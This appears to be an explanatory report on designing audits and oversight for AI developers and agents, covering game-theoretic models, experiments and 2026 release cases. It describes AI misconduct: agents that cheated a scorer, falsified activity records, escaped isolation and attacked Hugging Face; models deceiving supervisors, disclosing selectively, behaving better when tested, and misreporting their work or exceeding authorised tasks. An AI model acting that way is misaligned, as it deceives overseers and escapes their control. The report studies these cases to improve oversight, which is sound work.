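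Zhang and colleagues then tested five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. When the prompt listed the expected payoff beside each possible report, the models nearly always hid factors under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When the prompt described the rule but left out the payoffs, the models adapted much less. Repeated rounds with feedback moved them only weakly in the predicted direction.

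Choosing the largest number in a list is an easy test of strategic behaviour. The weaker response without the list suggests that an operator can't assume a model will work out the consequences of an audit rate from a sentence in its instructions. More capable models might do so, and the finding could soon be out of date.

The remedy may also suit a regulator that chooses which AI developers to audit by the number of incidents they report. If the same split carried over, the regulator could spend most of its budget on reported problems and a tenth on a lottery that includes every developer. But the simulated agent gained nothing from misconduct beyond avoiding the penalty. Deterring a developer with $200 million at stake would take a much larger lottery, and the deterrence condition is a better guide to its size.

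Models can also respond to the same oversight in opposite ways. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, had AI agents compete on price in a simulated two-seller market. Such agents often drift towards prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The researchers tried three kinds of oversight, in which a regulator only logged the agent's behaviour, asked it once to revise its price, or vetoed the price.

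The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. Asking for a revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3, whose prices moved past that level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three interventions. In its notes, it treated the regulator's limit as a threshold to stay just under, which resembles the bunching that Wang and colleagues looked for in training.

This experiment varied the type of oversight, not the chance of an audit. A veto also changes prices directly, so lower prices under a veto don't establish that the agent would behave better when no regulator is watching. The best oversight method differed between models, which is a more useful finding for an auditor. A developer that replaces its model may have to test its oversight again, even if the new model is more capable.

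Anto and Vazquez also compared what the agents wrote in private notes, in public justifications and in a structured disclosure form. Some agents wrote strategic reasoning in their notes but left it out of their public justifications, and sometimes the notes didn't reveal the strategy either. The form was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable. An auditor who reads only an agent's explanation of its own work could therefore miss the violation.

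*Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Scheurer and colleagues among the evidence that AI agents may disclose selectively or deceive when their objectives conflict with their supervisor's. In 2025 Anthropic found that one of its models misbehaved more in scenarios it described as real than in those it described as tests. The model sorted the scenarios itself, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If its belief caused the difference, a test would make the model look safer than it is.

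### Hiding whether a task is real

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. It can make good behaviour in an audit a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) works out what a developer could achieve if a model couldn't tell tests from real tasks. In the paper's setup, which has no fines, the developer gives an AI system some tests and then decides whether to deploy it. An aligned system shares the developer's preferences, and a misaligned one prefers a harmful action. The system doesn't remember earlier tests, and the real task looks exactly like them.

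Suppose a misaligned system values a harmful action in real use at 4, good behaviour in real use at −1, and never being deployed at 0. If it can recognise tests, it passes them all and then does harm. If it can't, it has to behave the same way in tests and in real use. Good behaviour gets it deployed, but it misses a chance to do harm if the task is real.

With one hidden test, the system's best plan under these payoffs is to behave well 40% of the time. It then has a 40% chance of passing and, if deployed, a 40% chance of behaving well. If it must pass nine tests, its best plan is to behave well 72% of the time, which gives it only about a 5% chance of passing all nine. Hidden tests therefore keep out most misaligned systems, which the researchers call screening, and make those that get through behave better than they would have otherwise, which they call disciplining.

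Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests, a developer can screen out misaligned systems almost perfectly. This holds even if the system gets imperfect clues about whether a task is real, as long as the developer can commit to its testing policy. If the system gets no clues, the developer can screen without this commitment but still needs it to get the most disciplined behaviour from a deployed system.

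A developer that can't erase a system's memory of tests could instead randomize the number of tests, so that a system which remembers three doesn't know whether the next task is a fourth. This can work as well as erasing the memory if the developer commits to it. But the developer must then deploy some systems after few or no tests, and a cautious developer will be tempted not to. Once the system expects the developer to break the commitment, the tests become worthless. A regulator has a similar problem when it would rather not stick to a random audit rate.

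These results assume that a system carefully plans how often to misbehave, though the tests of commercial models give little reason to expect this today. They also assume near-perfect imitations of real work, which may be feasible for short, self-contained tasks but would be much harder to create for an agent that spends days with access to a company's email and code.

Random checks on real work don't require auditors to imitate real tasks. *Blindfold* (2026) summarises a condition for such checks from Gans and Holden's 2026 paper, "When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?" Random oversight deters an agent that maximises its own payoff only if the agent can't learn about it before acting. Both the draw and the reasons behind it must therefore stay secret.

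*Blindfold* points out that a leak also makes the statistics unreliable, because the audited sample no longer represents the rest if an agent can still change its work after the draw. As with releases, the simplest protection is to draw the sample after the work is finished, which has few drawbacks when the work is a file. This doesn't suit actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, which have to be checked first.

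### Agents that expected a check

The largest known case of AI agents reacting to an expected check is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and an automated scorer would decide whether each had succeeded. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

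Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The agents soon found a way to produce answers in the correct form without doing the work, but they expected the scorer to read the record of how they had obtained each answer and reject any obtained by cheating.

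The expectation was reasonable. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) points out that the published description of the tasks includes such a check in the scoring. OpenAI's version of the scorer left it out. In the terms used for developers, the perceived audit rate was high although the true rate was zero.

Overestimating the audit rate does not always deter violations. These agents overestimated it, yet they kept cheating and looked for ways to defeat the check. METR's investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and classified 97 of them as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. Agents also worked on altering the records of their own activity, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, always on a small scale. None of this improved the agents' scores.

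The expected check probably failed to deter cheating for the same reason that sampled audits fail when the auditor can only block releases. An agent with an impossible task would fail whether it worked honestly or the scorer caught it cheating, so it had nothing to lose by cheating unless it expected some further penalty.

Graber builds a mathematical model of the next step, from cheating on the task to joining the attack. Call the agent's belief that the scorer checks records π. If there is no check, the agent's dishonest answer will pass anyway, and attacking only adds the risk that someone will shut the agent down. If there is a check, the answer will fail, so an attack that might alter the record is worth trying. The agent attacks when

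π × reach > (1 − π) × hazard,

where reach is how readily an attack could change the record, including with other agents' help, and hazard is the perceived risk of being shut down. The belief at which attacking starts to pay is therefore hazard / (hazard + reach).

If reach and hazard are equal, agents attack once they think a check is more likely than not. If reach is only a ninth of hazard, they attack only when they put the probability of a check above 90%. If they can't change the record at all and attacking carries some risk, they don't attack at any probability below 100%. Expecting an audit usually deters violations, but in this model a stronger expectation makes an attack more likely, because the agents have already cheated and can no longer choose to comply.

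In the model, convincing every agent that no check exists would prevent the attack. Graber calls this a poor policy, and it would invite agents to submit dishonest answers. He recommends putting the records beyond the agents' reach, which works without anyone having to know what the agents want or how strongly they believe the check exists.

Graber acknowledges the model's limits. The model covers the several hundred agents that responded to discoveries by others, but not the dozen or so that made them, so it can't explain when the attack happened. The simplest version correctly reproduced the extent of participation and the hour of the main surge, but missed other features of the record, which Graber added in stages. The model also assumes the attackers wanted a way to defeat the scorer, when most wanted information that might not have supplied one. Graber discloses that large language models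 helped substantially with the paper's code and text, and presents the paper as a worked example, which can't establish that the approach works in general.

The factual record also has gaps. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' work. The records were so long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents were often unreliable. Some communications were missing from the data. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says no redaction was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. What an agent writes while it works is also imperfect evidence of why it acted.

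An operator could reduce the temptation to cheat by giving agents partial credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. An agent caught cheating on such a task would then lose credit it could have earned honestly. The credit would have to be small enough to discourage agents from giving up on solvable tasks, a problem Agarwal and colleagues had when their solver declined nearly everything.

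A developer that has already launched a model without its hacking test is in a similar position to these agents, because it can no longer comply and can only confess or conceal. In the launch example, with a 25% audit rate and a 70% detection rate, the expected fine for staying silent is $210 million. If companies that confessed before the draw paid a reduced fine of $205 million, confessing would be slightly cheaper than staying silent, and the fine would still exceed the $200 million gain from skipping the test. But if the developer could alter its records and cut the detection rate to 10%, the expected fine for silence would fall to $30 million, and the developer would have no reason to confess or to run the test in the first place.

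## What audits could change in release decisions, and how to measure it

Since 2025, AI developers have changed several major releases after someone raised concerns. None of these releases was picked for review at random, and in two of the four best-known cases the main reviewers were the developer's own staff. The cases still show what a review can change, and how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether fear of getting caught affected the developer's decision.

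### Four releases that changed

Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version for deception and sabotage. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic published this result in the model's system card, the safety report that developers issue with a new model. Anthropic wrote that its own staff had largely seen the same behaviour. It mostly blamed a fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, which it had not yet addressed when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but judged from similar scenarios that this model behaved roughly like others in use.

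The change to Opus 4 looks like a correction prompted by Apollo's test, though Anthropic might have fixed the fault without it. Deterrence is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic commissioned the test and knew what Apollo would look for. The review may have had more effect on disclosure. Anthropic published Apollo's unwelcome advice at launch, while Google and OpenAI were facing criticism for late or missing safety reports (Fortune, 2025). An audit drawn at random after launch would have tested the version that customers received.

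Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It restored access on July 1, after training a new classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the technique in over 99% of cases.

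An outside finding and a government order therefore led to a correction. The order might also deter other developers, who now know that the government can force a product off the market at once. But developers can avoid a sanction only if they know what triggers it, and Anthropic said in its first statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the government's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic later promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models. This may be a response to the sanction, although the company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

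OpenAI's own evaluations led it to change its release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It released the model on September 3 but planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists internal changes, including an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it.

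The "critical" threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sets the precautions for each level of risk (Fortune, 2026), so a rule the company had written in advance explains much of what happened. Fear of outside scrutiny may have helped OpenAI keep to that rule, since METR and Redwood Research had just investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The public record doesn't show how much that fear mattered compared with concern about the model itself.

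Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, which gave OpenAI a political reason to look careful, but the test results were a reason to wait regardless of the meeting.

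OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the shelved GPT-6.1, on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the new model's system card, which rates it about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 had failed partly on honest reporting. Because the card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the new model may still be better than GPT-6.1, but the delay alone doesn't show that customers got a more honest model.

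In both Astra cases, staff found a problem and managers acted on it. The threat of an audit would matter most when staff find a problem and managers want to launch anyway. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. Outsiders would find it much harder to see cases where executives made that choice than to see these four, just as second-opinion files omit the operations that surgeons never proposed.

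### Ways around an audit

A developer audited only at launch can postpone the launch and keep using the model internally. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One option under discussion is to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources cited difficulty controlling the models, but audits limited to public releases would give developers another reason to keep models internal.

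"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. An unreleased model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, ITPro reports. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warns that before a model is launched, thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could sabotage research. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest.

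Developers could register each model before its first wide internal use, and the regulator could choose models to audit at random from that register. A model that stayed inside the company for a year would then be as likely to be audited as one that launched within a month. OpenAI's new evaluation before internal use would give auditors a dated decision to check.

Developers could also split up or relabel releases to stay below an audit threshold. There is no documented case of a frontier developer doing this, perhaps because so few laws require an audit. But names are already a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-6.2 Astra sounds like a minor update, yet OpenAI called it its first external release to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 have different names but share an underlying model.

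If a law required audits of 25% of major releases and no minor ones, the developer in the launch example could cut its expected fine from $210 million to zero by calling its release minor. To prevent this, the regulator could run quick checks on the labels of randomly chosen minor releases and fully audit any that turn out to be major. If quick checks catch 90% of wrong labels, the regulator would have to check about 27% of minor releases to bring the expected fine (0.27 × 0.9 × 0.7 × $1.2 billion, or about $204 million) just above the $200 million gain from skipping the hacking test.

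A subtler way for developers to avoid accountability is to make vaguer safety promises. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The allegations are unproven, but other companies' lawyers may conclude that specific assurances are dangerous to publish. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as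 AI Accountability* (2026) notes that federal consumer-protection officials can also act against deceptive claims about AI without an AI-specific law.

Regulators could counter vagueness by writing a minimum list of promises themselves. They could follow the example of Apollo's current work at OpenAI, which assesses specific claims. thezvi lists four, including that models have not attempted subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions, during internal use. Evidence could disprove that claim, which is hardly possible with a promise of "appropriate oversight". Regulators could also count the checkable promises in each company's framework before audits begin and every year after that.

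Frontier developers could launch abroad to avoid review, though there is no clear evidence that they do. The Fable 5 order applied only to foreign nationals but led Anthropic to withdraw the model from Americans too, so an online product is hard to restrict by nationality. Restricting it by country is easier, so a law could cover every model that a company develops, uses or sells in the jurisdiction, wherever it launches first. A developer could then escape the audit only by leaving the market altogether, which would be a serious loss in the United States or the EU but perhaps an acceptable one in a small state.

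Audits could also delay safe and useful models, and Fable 5 is the best evidence of this. Users lost access for nearly three weeks because of a technique that, in Anthropic's tests, revealed nothing that several weaker models couldn't find. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

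An audit after launch delays a release only if the developer holds the model back for fear of the audit. To limit that fear, the regulator could say in advance which findings would force a withdrawal. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks are rated on how much ability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them. An auditor with a similar scale could allow a month to fix a minor fault and order a withdrawal only for a serious one.

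### Assigning audit rates by lottery

An experiment could show what would have happened with fewer audits. The regulator would randomly assign each newly registered model a low audit rate, say 5%, or a high one, say 25%, and tell the developer the rate before safety testing starts. Later, an outside team would examine a random sample from both groups by the same method. The difference between the groups' violation rates would be the effect of the higher audit rate. Litschig and Zamboni used much the same design in Brazil, with towns in place of models.

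The measuring team's checks are audits too, so if the team examined every release and the regulator fined every violation the team found, both groups would face an audit rate of 100%. The regulator would therefore have to promise not to fine anyone for what the team finds, unless it had separately selected that release for an ordinary audit. The team would still report serious dangers so that the developer could fix them.

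Checks without fines might make engineers in both groups more careful, as second opinions without a veto may have done with doctors. The experiment would then measure only the effect of the extra risk of a fine, and would miss the effect of having outsiders look at the work. A third group without any checks would not help much, because nobody would know its violation rate.

The team should not know which audit rate a release faced. Where it can, it should retest a preserved copy of the model instead of relying on the developer's report. Olken's engineers similarly dug up the roads in Indonesia. The analysis should count every registered model in its original group, even if the developer relabelled it, launched it abroad or never launched it. Otherwise a developer that hid its worst models would seem to have improved.

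Researchers could also use the register to measure the unwanted responses. If models with the high audit rate spent longer in internal use, that would suggest displacement. If they passed all their tests and still launched later than the others, that would suggest the threat of an audit was delaying safe models.

### How long the experiment would take

Suppose eight developers make 48 releases a year between them, counting smaller ones. At the low audit rate 30% of releases involve a violation, and the regulator hopes that the high rate will halve this to 15%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. By those standards, the number of releases needed in each group is roughly

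n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates. For 30% and 15%, n is about 118. Two groups need 236 releases, which is about five years' worth if the team checks every one. At $2 million per check, the bill would be about $472 million. Checking a random half of releases would halve the yearly cost but double the time to ten years.

Halving the violation rate would be a large effect, close to the fall in corrupt purchases that Litschig and Zamboni found in Brazil. The table shows how long it would take to detect effects of the same relative size as some found in other fields.

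| Violation rate falls from 30% to | Effect of similar relative size | Releases per group | Years at 48 releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Corrupt purchases in Brazilian towns at high risk of audit | 118 | 5 |
| 21% | Missing road spending in Indonesian villages | 364 | 15 |
| 27.6% | Corruption in Brazilian towns after a past audit | About 5,600 | 233 |
| 28.5% | Caesareans proposed in the Latin American trial | About 14,400 | 601 |

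In practice, the experiment could not detect effects as small as those in the last two rows. The first two rows are optimistic because they hold only if the team finds every violation. If it finds 70%, the rates it observes are 21% and 10.5% instead of 30% and 15%. Each group then needs about 185 releases, and the experiment takes nearly eight years.

Releases by one developer are also not independent, because the same managers and habits shape all of them. This matters little if every developer has some releases at each audit rate. But a developer that tightens its procedures for releases with a high audit rate may do the same for its other releases, and comparing the two groups would then underestimate the effect of audits.

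Assigning each developer to a single audit rate avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because releases by the same developer are correlated. With four developers in each group and a correlation of 0.1, even an endless experiment would provide no more information than 40 independent releases per group. Getting as much information as 118 independent releases would take at least 12 developers per group, more than there are in the whole industry in this example. If the correlation were only 0.02, eight developers in total would be enough, but the experiment would take about 12 years.

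As a compromise, the researchers could switch every developer between the two rates each year, in random order, and compare each developer with itself. Habits from one year could carry over into the next, so the researchers might have to ignore the first few months after each switch, which would lengthen the experiment again.

A regulator could read too much into its first results, because a few clean audits are weak evidence that violations are rare. Five clean audits in a row are compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%, since at that rate five random releases would all be clean about 5% of the time. If the audits miss 30% of violations, the upper limit rises to 64%. Even if they miss none, lowering the limit to 26% takes ten clean audits in a row, and bringing it below 5% takes 59.

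### Learning sooner from smaller units

A release file contains many separate claims, for example that a test ran on the final version of the model or that a named manager approved an exception. If each file has 20, then 48 releases a year provide 960 claims. These aren't independent, because a team that is careless about one claim is probably careless about others. With a correlation of 0.2 within each file, the 960 claims provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. That would be enough to detect a fall in the share of false claims from 30% to 15% in about 14 months.

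The team could check five randomly chosen claims per file instead of all 20 and get the same answer in about 21 months, with a quarter of the checking. Similarities between files from the same developer would lengthen both estimates. The claims must also be narrow enough to check quickly. Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models are so broad that six people will spend four months checking them.

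Internal approvals are another possible unit. A developer may approve several versions of a model for its own staff before it launches one, so approvals could accumulate faster than releases. Auditors could quickly check whether each evaluation finished before anyone got access. But accurate logs and timely approvals don't make a release safe, so a regulator should choose to audit claims that the release decision depends on, such as the claim that the hacking test finished before launch, and keep measuring the violation rate for whole releases.

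Comparing states would be a poor way to measure how audits affect the release of frontier models. Researchers often estimate a law's effect by comparing places that adopt it early with places that adopt it later, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, while California and New York do not. But developers usually release the same model across the country, so an audit for Illinois also covers the model that Californians use, and there is no unaudited group. If two states each independently gave every release a 25% chance of being audited, each release would have a 44% chance of at least one audit.

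Comparing releases before and after 2028 wouldn't solve this, because models, tests and public pressure will also change. Comparing states is more promising for products that differ between them, such as a system that one state's hospitals buy.

A legislature could create a better comparison by choosing half the developers by lot to face random audits from the first year and starting the rest in the second. The first year would provide only 24 releases per group, enough to reliably detect a fall from 30% to about 2% but not a smaller one. Those releases would contain 480 claims per group, which would provide about as much information as 100 independent claims, close to the 118 needed to detect a halving. But with only four developers in each group, one unusually careless company could still determine the result.
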